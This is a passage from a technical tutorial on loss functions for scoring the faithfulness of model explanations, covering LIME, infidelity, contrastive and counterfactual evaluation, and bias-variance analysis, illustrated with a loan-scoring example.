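The effect of low income is correct, but the explanation gives d a score of 66.7, while the model gives it 70. LIME does not have to match the model at the input it explains. Here, the 3.3-point error on d allows a smaller error on c.

This example includes every possible altered version, which is rarely practical because a text of 30 different words has about a billion. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples when they timed LIME. Explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for Inception, an image classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting these explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

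A local explanation can reveal a fault that accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

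The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason. A linear explanation can also fail when the model is highly non-linear even close to x. The weighted loss then stays high, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user an estimate of this loss.

### Full scores or only the predicted class

LIME and agreement treat a classifier differently, since LIME tries to match a probability and agreement considers only which class comes out on top. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, set out this choice for explanations of image classifiers in terms of named concepts. Such an explanation might say that a network recognises bedrooms by beds and pillows. It has one function that turns the network's internal features into scores for each concept, and another that combines these into scores for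 each class. They define three levels of faithfulness:

| Level | What the explanation has to match | On which images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful | All class scores | All possible images | Distance between the score vectors |
| Somewhat faithful | All class scores | A labelled test collection | Squared error |
| Least faithful | Only the predicted class | A labelled test collection | Cross-entropy |

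Nobody can compute a loss over all possible images, so only the lower two levels are usable in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend matching all the scores for developers who want to debug a model, and matching the predicted class for users who want to understand one decision.

Cross-entropy here is the log loss on the class that the model chose. Suppose a model gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.6 and "studio" 0.4. An explanation that reproduces these numbers has a squared error of zero and a cross-entropy of 0.51. One that gives "bedroom" 0.99 has a squared error of 0.30, summed over both classes, but a cross-entropy of only 0.01. The second explanation predicts the chosen class better but conveys less accurately how close the decision was. Zero-one loss is the same for both, because both put "bedroom" first. Zero-one loss is also hard to use for fitting, since a small change in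 an explanation's weights usually leaves the loss unchanged. This is a reason to fit with cross-entropy and report agreement afterwards.

The experiments in *UFO* used a network that recognises scenes. The table gives the average distance between the network's class scores and those of explanations whose concept scores could take any value.

| Task | Fitted to all scores | Fitted to the predicted class |
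|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 0.93 | 15.08 |
| 16 groups of scenes | 1.26 | 9.81 |
| Individual scenes | 2.20 | 23.80 |

The direction of the result is expected, because the first kind of explanation was fitted to minimise nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The gap is large because cross-entropy barely constrains the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change the predicted class, and it lowers the loss when that class is correct.

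The loss also affected which concepts appeared in the explanation. With the collection's own concept labels, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against "bedroom") and pillow when the explanation had to match all scores. When it had to match only the predicted class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared six kinds of explanation, varying both the loss and the way of representing concepts. A pair typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a class. Readers therefore need to know which loss produced a list of concepts.

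### Relevance error

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, use one loss for both numerical outputs and classes. They code each feature as −1 or +1 and scale the model's outputs to lie between −1 and +1. For two outputs y and y′, the loss is

ℓ(y, y′) = ¼ (y − y′)²

For a two-class model that returns only −1 or +1, a quarter of the squared difference between two outputs is the same as zero-one loss. The loss is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they disagree, since the difference is then 2 or −2 and its square is 4.

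An explanation in this framework is a list of weights w, and its prediction for an input z is w · z, the sum of each weight times the corresponding feature. At most k weights can be nonzero. The explanation must also match the model's output at the explained input x, so that w · x = f(x). Koriche and colleagues call this condition anchoring. In one of their examples, a customer pays 8% interest on a loan. A low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11, which add up to 8.

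The relevance error of w is the average of ℓ(f(z), f(x)) over all inputs z for which w · z = w · x. The explanation does not distinguish these inputs from x, and the error measures how much the model's output on them differs from its output on x. For example, suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%. If the lender refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

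For the lender who refuses only d, approval counts as +1 and refusal as −1. An explanation that gives low income a weight of −1 and ignores missed payments predicts refusal for both c and d. The lender approves c, so the relevance error at d is 0.5 if all applicants are equally likely. Giving each feature a weight of −0.5 separates d from the other applicants and reduces the relevance error to 0.

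Minimising relevance error exactly is computationally intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead. This is the average of ℓ(w · z, f(z)) over all inputs, which has the general form given at the start of this section. The fidelity error no longer equals zero-one loss for a two-class model, because w · z can be any number. With weights of −0.5, the prediction is 0 for both b and c, while the model returns +1, so each has a loss of 0.25. The fidelity error is 0.125 even though the relevance error is 0.

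Koriche and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two errors. They make inputs near x more likely by setting the probability of z in proportion to exp(−σ × number of features in which z differs from x). A larger σ concentrates the test around x, whereas in LIME a larger σ widens it. The bound is

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

An anchored explanation predicts f(x) for every input that matches x on the features it uses. On those inputs, fidelity error and relevance error measure the same thing. Relevance error averages over those inputs alone, so it is at most the fidelity error divided by their total probability. Each of the k features matches x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−σ)), so the total probability is at least that number to the power k. For five features, relevance error is therefore at most 32 times fidelity error when all inputs are equally likely, and at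 most about 1.9 times when σ = 2. The explanation that uses only low income reaches the bound, with a fidelity error of 0.25, a factor of 2 and a relevance error of 0.5.

The bound doesn't hold in the other direction. An explanation can have a low relevance error and still be wrong about the inputs it distinguishes from x, so minimising fidelity error may overlook some relevant explanations.

Koriche and colleagues compared their two methods for fitting anchored explanations against LIME and MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models. MAPLE consistently used more features than allowed. LIME kept to the limit but did not reproduce the model's output at x. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their methods, which they attribute to its not being anchored. Anchoring has this effect in the loan example, where forcing the one-feature explanation to give d exactly 70 raises the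 weighted sum of squared errors from 50 to 66.7, because the prediction for c then moves to 70 as well. Their framework is designed to optimise relevance error, and both of their methods consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME.

### The restatement problem

Anchoring is a reasonable requirement, since an explanation that gets the explained case wrong may confuse a reader. However, it is not a sufficient test, because a statement that only repeats the model's output, such as "Applicant d scores 70", always passes.

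Writing the explanation as a formula does not help. Koriche and colleagues start one of their algorithms from an explanation that assigns all of f(x) to the starting value and nothing to any feature, which satisfies anchoring. SHAP explanations must satisfy "local accuracy", which Subhash and colleagues define as an exact match between explanation and model at the explained input. A false explanation can also pass this test. For example, swapping the weights of the two features still gives d a score of exactly 70. The table shows how three anchored explanations of d's score perform on all four applicants.

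| Explanation of d's score | Squared error at d | Mean squared error on all four | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 0 | 1,050 | −1.47 |
| 20 + 40 × (missed payment) + 10 × (low income) | 0 | 450 | −0.06 |
| 20 + 10 × (missed payment) + 40 × (low income) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the other applicants reveal which explanation is right.

This problem may explain a result for LIME in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018). The researchers trained networks to classify handwritten digits and film reviews. The networks received clean inputs, but the researchers added random noise to the features LIME used to explain them. However noisy the features were, the explanations matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. The same happened when the researchers removed features at random. They conclude that such explanations can overfit and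 are likely to mislead. LIME fits new weights for every input, so it can reach the right output for each one even if the features carry little information. Using one input's weights to predict the outputs for other inputs would be a harder test.

Relevance error can also be trivially zero. If an explanation uses every feature, there may be no other input that matches x on those features, and the error is then zero whatever the model does. The limit of k features is meant to prevent this, but it only works if k is well below the total number of features. In the loan model, two features are enough to distinguish d from every other input.

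Testing on other inputs is also of little use if those inputs have too little weight. Suppose the evaluator tests "70 for everyone" on all four applicants, but each changed feature divides the weight by 100. The weighted mean squared error is then only 16.9, which looks better than B's 36. But always predicting the weighted mean output gives an error of 16.7 under the same weights, so the R-squared of "70 for everyone" is slightly below zero. Evaluators should therefore report a local loss alongside the loss of a constant prediction, using the same inputs and weights for both. They should also test on inputs that the method did not use to fit the explanation, as in *UFO*, where Ramaswamy and colleagues set aside a fifth of their labelled images for testing.

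## Loss functions for contrastive explanations

The loss for a contrastive explanation compares the difference between the model's outputs, Δ = f(x) − f(x′), with q, the difference a reader predicts from the explanation. If the explanation is a formula g, the reader calculates q = g(x) − g(x′). If it is a statement such as "low income adds 40 points", the reader can use 40 as q. The evaluator averages the loss over a set of pairs. The usual benchmark is the no-change baseline, which predicts q = 0 for every pair.

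### Size, direction and change

The right loss depends on whether the explanation gives the size of the difference, its direction, or only whether the output changes.

| Claim | Loss for one pair | What the loss leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference | (q − Δ)² | Any error that is the same at both inputs |
| Direction | 0 if q and Δ have the same sign, otherwise 1 | The sizes of q and Δ |
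| Direction, with a degree of confidence | log(1 + e^(−s·q/τ)) | The size of Δ |
| Whether the class changes (a flip) | 0 if prediction and model agree, otherwise 1 | Which class each input gets |
| Whether the output changes by more than t | 0 if prediction and model agree, otherwise 1 | The direction, and the distance from t |

In the third row, s is +1 if Δ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and τ is a scale that the evaluator sets.

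For applicant b compared with applicant a, explanation A has a squared error of 0, because its 10-point overstatement cancels in the subtraction. Explanation B predicts a difference of −2 instead of +10, so its squared error is (−2 − 10)² = 144. A prediction of +22 would have the same squared error, even though it gets the direction right. Someone who mainly wants to know which applicant is riskier should check the direction separately.

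Sign accuracy is the share of pairs for which the explanation gives the right direction of the difference. It weights a tiny difference as much as a large one, which is a problem when the outputs are estimates. Suppose a language model refuses one prompt in 7 of 100 runs and another in 8 of 100. The standard error of the difference is nearly 4 percentage points, so another hundred runs of each prompt could easily reverse the order. Evaluators can leave out pairs whose outputs are this close.

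The pairwise logistic loss turns q into a probability that x has the higher output, 1 / (1 + e^(−q/τ)), and applies log loss to it. With τ = 10, explanation A gives a probability of 0.73 that b scores higher than a, and its loss is 0.31. B gives 0.45 and has a loss of 0.80. This loss changes smoothly with q, so a program can minimise it when fitting an explanation. However, a prediction that b scores 1,000 points more than a would have a loss of almost zero, so fitting by this loss alone favours explanations that exaggerate the difference.

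The table gives the average losses for the two pairs that differ only in the missed payment (b compared with a, and d compared with c). A flip is a change between approval and refusal at the lender's cut-off of 65.

| Average loss | A | B | No-change baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 144 | 100 |
| Wrong direction | 0 | 1 | predicts no direction |
| Logistic loss, τ = 10 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
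| Wrong about a flip | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong about a change of more than 5 points | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B gets both flips right even though it gets the decisions on c and d the wrong way round. The two decisions still differ, so the flip loss is zero. A wrongly implies that the lender refuses both, so it misses the flip. But a reader who already knows that c scores 60 would do better with A, since adding 10 points gives 70 and a refusal. With B, the same reader would get 58 and wrongly expect an approval. Evaluators who score flips therefore need to report whether the simulator saw the model's output at one of the two inputs.

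### Infidelity and correlation

Squared error on differences suits feature attributions, which often come without a starting value. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use it to define a measure called infidelity. Let Φ be a list of weights that explains the output at x, with one weight for each feature, and let I be a random change that the evaluator subtracts from x. Then

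infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where E is the average over the possible changes. The product I · Φ is the difference that the weights predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the difference that the evaluator observes. The reference input is x − I.

To score the loan explanations at applicant d, write d as (1, 1), for a missed payment and a low income.

| I | Reference input | Model's difference | Predicted by A's weights | Predicted by B's weights |
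|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | c | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | b | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| (1, 1) | a | 50 | 50 | 38 |

If the three changes are equally likely, A has an infidelity of 0 and B has (144 + 0 + 144) / 3 = 96. A list of zeros would have an infidelity equal to the average squared change in the output, which is the loss of the no-change baseline.

The result depends heavily on the distribution of I. If the evaluator only compares d with a, any two weights that add up to 50 have zero infidelity, even 40 for a missed payment and 10 for low income. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known attribution methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Shapley values are optimal for a distribution whose formula gives unlimited weight to removing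 every feature at once, which forces the attributions to add up to the whole difference.

For a given distribution, minimising infidelity is the same as fitting a linear regression of the observed differences on I, with no starting value:

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ × E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))]

The minimum infidelity may be above zero. The moving-company model that Merrick and Taly examined returns 1 only for a man who is a good lifter, so removing either feature or both lowers his score by 1. No list of weights can predict all three drops, because the two features interact. If the three removals are equally likely, the best weights are 2/3 for each feature, with an infidelity of 1/9, while the Shapley values of 1/2 have an infidelity of 1/6.

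In experiments on images, Yeh and colleagues blanked out random squares of pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the explanation they fitted to these changes had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for both the gradient and integrated gradients. The fitted explanation was bound to do well, since the test used the same kind of change. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the changes for which Shapley values are optimal, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

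They also checked whether low infidelity helps people. They trained two models to tell birds from frogs in pictures with captions, so that one model relied only on the image and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations of both models and guessed whether each model used the image or the caption.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
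| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the image | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Fitted to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so only the fitted explanation clearly helped. The researchers had fitted it to the effects of removing the left or right half of the picture, the same effects the participants had to judge. The study was also small, with each participant making two guesses per explanation.

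An older approach correlates the two differences. Yeh and colleagues replaced correlation with squared error, partly because squared error is easier to minimise, but Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, kept correlation. They reset a random set of features to baseline values, add up those features' attributions, and record how much the output changes. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the sums and the changes over many sets of the same size.

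Correlation does not depend on scale, so weights of 1 and 4 for the loan model score the same as the true 10 and 40. Because every set has the same size, adding a constant to every attribution does not change the correlation either. With two features and sets of one feature, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, as long as the two attributions differ. At applicant d, explanation B scores 1 because it gives low income the larger weight. Over all three sets of features in the infidelity table, B still scores 0.96, although it has the wrong sign for a missed payment. Correlation is useful for comparing attributions in arbitrary units, but it does not test whether a claim such as "adds 10 points" is correct.

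### Effects of changing a concept in a text

A lender can change one entry in a record, but changing how a restaurant review describes the food means rewriting the review. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 real reviews and paid people to change how each text described the food, service, ambiance or noise while trying to keep everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. For a model that predicts star ratings, the measured effect of an edit is the model's output on the edited text minus its output on the original. Explanation methods have to estimate this effect without seeing the edited text.

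The output is a list of scores, one for each rating, so the effect is a vector. Abraham and colleagues compare the estimated effect with the measured one in three ways:

- L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors, so it reflects errors in both direction and size.
- Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors.
- Norm difference is the gap between the vectors' lengths, whatever their directions.

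With a single loan score, each vector has one entry. For a missed payment, B's estimate of −2 against the true +10 gives an L2 distance of 12, a norm difference of 8 and a cosine distance of 2, the largest possible. An estimate of −10 would have a norm difference of zero despite its wrong sign, and an estimate of +1,000 would have a cosine distance of zero despite being 100 times the true change. Cosine distance is also undefined for the no-change baseline, because a vector of zeros has no direction.

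The main experiment tested explanations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and a simple baseline beat nearly every published method. The baseline finds another real review whose aspects have the ratings that the edit was meant to produce, then subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on that one. The baseline did better partly because it used the direction of the edit and the predicted ratings for every aspect, while several of the published methods had neither.

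These results are now mainly of historical interest, and a successor appeared in January 2026. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that CEBaB's reviews are short, that it covers only four concepts, and that a person's edit only approximates the text that a different meal would have produced. They instead generate both texts of each pair. In one of their three data sets, a program computes a job applicant's characteristics from random noise and equations that define which characteristics influence which. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these characteristics. For the second text, the program changes one characteristic, recalculates those that depend on it and keeps the noise fixed, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same persona and template.

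The pairs therefore measure a different effect from CEBaB's. In the equations for job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, so changing the gender may change those as well. The measured effect includes these indirect changes, whereas CEBaB's editors tried to hold everything else constant, so an explanation could be right about one effect and wrong about the other.

Toker and colleagues report the mean of CEBaB's three distances and add order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation correctly identifies which of two possible changes to the same text raises the model's probability for each class more. A perfect explanation has a distance of zero and an order-faithfulness of one. The best method finds a similar text that already has the changed characteristic, using a network trained on the same task to judge similarity. Averaged over five models, its distance was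 0.34 and its order-faithfulness 0.74. Asking a language model to write the changed text gave 0.55 and 0.49, although earlier work had found that this approach beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editors well, which helps only when human edits are the standard.

Order-faithfulness can miss a wrong direction. Explanation B gets a perfect 1 on the loan model because it correctly orders the effects of changing the missed payment and changing the income for each of the four applicants. The mean distance combines three kinds of error, so it is hard to tell from a value of 0.34 whether a method gets the direction or the size wrong. The eight methods in the study don't include a baseline that predicts no change. This would have been a useful comparison for GPT-4o, whose predictions changed little in response to some characteristics, such as an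 applicant's gender.

### Counterfactual explanations

The standard method for finding counterfactual explanations, which give the model's output at an altered input, comes from Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. To explain the output at x, they choose a target output y′ and search for an input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + D(x, x′)

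where D is a distance between inputs. They raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to the target. *ReasonX* (2026), a recent tool for explaining decision trees, still starts from this objective but lets users add constraints and choose between distances.

The squared term measures how close the search came to its target, not whether the explanation is true. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts diabetes risk, with a target score of 0.5. In one explanation, a patient would score 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. The search missed its target by 0.01, but the explanation gives the model's output correctly, so its fidelity loss is zero apart from rounding.

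The distance determines which of many true statements the reader gets. Wachter and colleagues also explained a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, by looking for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, plain squared distance led to a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. They then divided the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread and added up the absolute values. This distance favours changing few features, and it led to an exam score of 32.4 with the same grade average. Both answers reach the target, so a loss on the output alone would not distinguish between them.

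To score a counterfactual explanation, the evaluator runs the model on x′ to check that it gives the stated output, measures the distance from x, and judges whether x′ could exist. A method that queries the model during its search will nearly always pass the first check, just as a statement that repeats f(x) always passes a test at x. A harder test is what else the explanation lets the reader predict. For Black students, the law-school counterfactuals changed race as well as the exam score, which revealed that the model used race. White students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, so a reader who saw only those might wrongly conclude that race did not matter.

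### Logic-based explanations

Some explanations name the features to change without giving new values. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the predicted class while all other features stay fixed. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. For the refusal of applicant d, {missed payment} and {income} are both contrastive explanations, since changing either one can lead to approval. For the approval of applicant a, the only one is {missed payment, income}, because the applicant is refused only if both change.

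An abductive explanation is the opposite kind of set, a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. Applicant a's high income guarantees approval, and so does the absence of a missed payment. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A program can therefore compute one kind from the other.

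Evaluators can also use this relationship to find missing explanations. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "read" for a short item by a known author in a new thread, and Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new thread" as the only abductive explanation. But under its rules, the model predicts "skip" for a short item by an unknown author in an old thread, so {thread, author} is a contrastive explanation, as is {length}. "Short and known author" must then be a second abductive explanation, and the rules confirm that it guarantees "read".

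The basic score for a logic-based contrastive explanation is zero-one loss on two questions: whether some change to the named features alters the class, and whether the set of features is minimal. One successful change is enough to show that the class can be altered, but showing that no change works may require trying every combination of values. Some researchers apply a stricter requirement than minimality and look for the set with the fewest features of all. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), a paper on networks built from sums of small components, leaves a guaranteed method for one class of these networks to future work.

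An explanation can pass both checks and still leave a reader unable to predict much. If income is a yes-or-no feature, "changing income would alter the decision" identifies the change. If income is an amount in dollars, the reader does not know whether to raise or lower it, or by how much.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, apply the same definitions to concepts such as "harbour" in a photograph. They erase concepts from the network's internal representation of the image and check whether the predicted class changes. They acknowledge that erasing one concept may also alter the strength of others, so a change in the predicted class is weaker evidence than it would be for a loan record with one altered entry. The altered representation may also not correspond to any real photograph.

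### Choosing pairs

All of these scores depend on which inputs the evaluator compares. Changing one feature at a time shows which claim is wrong, but it can create impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Pairs of real cases avoid this. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training example whose label differs from the model's prediction for x. The model's prediction for that example may differ from its label, so the evaluator still has to run the model on both inputs. Real cases also tend to differ in several features, which makes errors harder to trace. Random pairs show how well an explanation handles typical differences between cases, but a few large differences can dominate the average.

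The loan model has six possible pairs, and the table groups them by what differs.

| Pairs | Mean squared error of A | Mean squared error of B | No-change baseline | Skill score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the missed payment differs (2) | 0 | 144 | 100 | −0.44 |
| Only income differs (2) | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1 |
| Both differ (2) | 0 | 144 | 1,700 | 0.92 |
| All six pairs | 0 | 96 | about 1,133 | 0.92 |

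Explanation A predicts every difference exactly, although B predicted the scores themselves better. B's skill score over all six pairs is high (0.92) mainly because most of the variation comes from income, which B gets right. On the pairs where only the missed payment differs, assuming that nothing changes would give better predictions than B does. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of change, or at least weighting each kind equally, keeps the largest effects from hiding errors about the others.

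The no-change baseline matters even more for yes-or-no claims. If most of a model's hundreds of inputs hardly affect its decision, changing one at random might alter the decision in only 5% of pairs. A reader who always predicts "no change" would then be right 95% of the time without any explanation. If the test set included only pairs in which the decision changes, a reader who always predicts a change would be right every time, so a useful test set needs both kinds of pair.

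## Why the two kinds of score can rank explanations differently

Explanation B predicts the four loan scores better than A does, but A better predicts the differences between them. The error of the prediction g(x) at an input x is e(x) = g(x) − f(x), so the error in the predicted difference between x and x′ is e(x) − e(x′). A single-point score depends on how large the errors are, while a contrastive score depends on how much they differ.

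### Bias, variance and correlation

Let b be the average error over the test inputs, which statisticians call the bias. Each error is b plus a deviation, e(x) − b. Squaring this sum gives b² + 2b(e(x) − b) + (e(x) − b)². The middle term averages to zero because the deviations do, which leaves

single-point squared error = b² + Var(e)

where Var(e), the variance, is the average squared deviation.

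For pairs, suppose that both members have the same distribution, so that each input comes first as often as it comes second. Evaluators can always arrange this by counting every pair in both orders, which doesn't change the squared errors. Both members then have the same bias, and it cancels in the subtraction. Squaring the difference between the two deviations and averaging gives Var(e) + Var(e) − 2r Var(e), where r is the correlation between the errors at the two inputs, or

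contrastive squared error = 2 Var(e) × (1 − r)

Explanation A's error is +10 for every applicant, so its bias is 10 and its variance is 0. Its single-point error is 100, but its contrastive error is 0 on any set of pairs, because a constant offset of any size cancels when two applicants are compared.

Explanation B has errors of +6, −6, +6 and −6 for applicants a, b, c and d. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 36. When two applicants differ only in the missed payment, one error is +6 and the other is −6, so r = −1 and the contrastive error is 2 × 36 × 2 = 144. When they differ only in income, the two errors are equal, so r = +1 and the contrastive error is 0.

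The scores can also disagree when neither explanation has any bias. Consider a third formula:

14 + 10 × (missed payment) + 52 × (low income)

Its errors are −6, −6, +6 and +6, so it ties with B on single points. Each formula gets wrong the pairs that the other gets right.

| Pairs | r for B | Squared error of B | r for the third formula | Squared error of the third formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
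| Only the missed payment differs | −1 | 144 | +1 | 0 |
| Only income differs | +1 | 0 | −1 | 144 |
| Both differ | −1 | 144 | −1 | 144 |
| All six pairs | −1/3 | 96 | −1/3 | 96 |

As in the last row, r is −1/(n − 1) for every explanation if an evaluator uses every pair of n different inputs equally often. The contrastive score then ranks explanations by their variance alone, and it can disagree with the single-point score only because of bias. If the evaluator instead chooses pairs for what differs between them, r varies from one explanation to another, so the two scores can also disagree because of differences in r.

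### Bounds and anchors

A correlation cannot be lower than −1, so the contrastive error is at most 4 Var(e), which is at most four times the single-point error. An explanation reaches this limit only if it has no bias and its errors are equal and opposite within every pair. B reaches it on the missed-payment pairs, where its contrastive error is 144 and its single-point error is 36.

The bound guarantees that any explanation with a single-point error below 25 will beat the no-change baseline on the missed-payment pairs, where the baseline has a squared error of 100. B's error of 36 is too large for this guarantee to apply, even though its R-squared is 0.92. The bound holds only if both tests use the same inputs with the same weights. If the single-point test covers 1,000 applicants and the pairs involve only ten of them, large errors on those ten will hardly affect the single-point score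 but could make the contrastive score much worse.

No bound holds in the other direction. Adding a million to every prediction leaves the contrastive error unchanged and makes the single-point error enormous.

But if the reader knows the model's output at one input, x₀, they can predict its output at x by adding the predicted change in output from x₀ to x.

anchored prediction = f(x₀) + g(x) − g(x₀)

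The error of this prediction is e(x) − e(x₀), which is the contrastive error for the pair. A reader who knows that applicant a scores 20 can use A to correctly predict 30, 60 and 70 for the others.

An anchor can also make predictions worse. With the same anchor, B gives 18, 60 and 58 for b, c and d. The mean squared error over all four applicants rises from 36 to 72, because the reader has subtracted B's error at a from every prediction. In general, the mean squared error after anchoring is Var(e) + (b − e(x₀))². If the reader picks the anchor at random, this averages 2 Var(e), so anchoring helps on average only when b² is larger than Var(e). A reader who knows several outputs can do better by subtracting the explanation's average error at those inputs, which comes closer to removing only the bias.

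### Pairs that are close together

When the model and the explanation are both smooth, errors at neighbouring inputs are nearly equal. The contrastive error shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach each other, but so does the difference that the explanation has to predict. Dividing by the distance h between the inputs gives a quantity that does not vanish:

((e(x + h) − e(x)) / h)² → e′(x)² as h → 0

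Here e′(x) is the slope of the error, the explanation's slope minus the model's. For very close pairs, the contrastive score therefore measures whether the explanation correctly describes how fast the model's output changes. The skill score against the no-change baseline makes this adjustment automatically, because the baseline's loss shrinks at the same rate.

Small errors can have steep slopes. Suppose that inputs range from 0 to 1, the explanation is g(x) = x, and its error is

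e(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x)

The error never exceeds 0.01, and its mean square is 0.00005, which gives an R-squared of about 0.999. But the slope of the error is 10 cos(1000x), so the model's slope varies between −9 and 11, while the explanation's slope is always 1. On very close pairs, the explanation's skill score is only about 0.02.

Whether this matters depends on which inputs the reader wants to compare. For inputs 0.1 apart, the model's ripples hardly affect the difference between its outputs, and the skill score is at least 0.98. But the explanation would badly mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a tiny change.

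An accurate slope also limits how much the error can differ from one point to another. If the slope of the error stays between -0.1 and 0.1 for inputs from 0 to 1, the error cannot vary by more than 0.1 over that range. The constant offset remains unknown, but knowing the error at one point would supply it.

### Attribution methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular attribution methods all approximate the explained model near an input x₀ with a linear model. The methods differ in their loss and in their neighbourhood, the altered inputs on which the two models should agree. Four methods fit the explained model's outputs, using squared error. The other four fit its slopes, using gradient matching, which is the squared distance between the slopes of the two models.

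| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features switched off at random, with LIME's distance weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off at random, with weights that produce Shapley values | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Squared error |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Random noise added to x₀ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients | Random noise added to x₀ | Gradient matching |
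| Plain gradient | Noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | x₀ multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | x₀ multiplied by a number close to 1 | Gradient matching |

Han and colleagues prove that the gradient-matching loss is zero exactly when the two models differ by a constant throughout the neighbourhood. Fitting with this loss therefore finds a linear model's weights but not its starting value. They fix this with an anchor, setting the starting value to f(0), the model's output when every feature is zero. In the loan model, applicant a has every feature at zero, so a's score gives the missing starting value of 20.

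Different losses can still lead to the same explanation. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same noise, and Han and colleagues cite a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that the two methods converge to the same result on average. This happens because the slope of the best-fitting line equals the model's average slope when the noise is normally distributed. For the rippling model above, a neighbourhood much wider than the ripples would give a slope of about 1 under either loss. That line would have a tiny squared error but a large slope error.

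Attributions can also come in different units. When Han and colleagues explained a linear regression, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered its weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If a model adds 2 points per year of age, the second group of methods gives a ten-year-old's age a contribution of 20. A reader who takes 20 as the effect of one more year will overestimate that effect tenfold.

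Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any allowed explanation can achieve over all inputs. For every explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d. This is because every explanation has a loss of at least d at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. For the loan model, a linear formula fits perfectly, so d is zero and the bound is trivial. For the moving-company model, which recommends only men who are good lifters, d is above zero because any formula with a starting value and one weight per feature must miss some applicant's score by at least 0.25.

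In one experiment, the choice of input pairs changed which explanation methods did best. The researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from countries' demographic, economic and health data, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important. If an explanation is good, altering these features should barely change the output. When the researchers replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Both tests compare the network's outputs before and after an alteration, so this is a disagreement between two contrastive scores that use different reference inputs.

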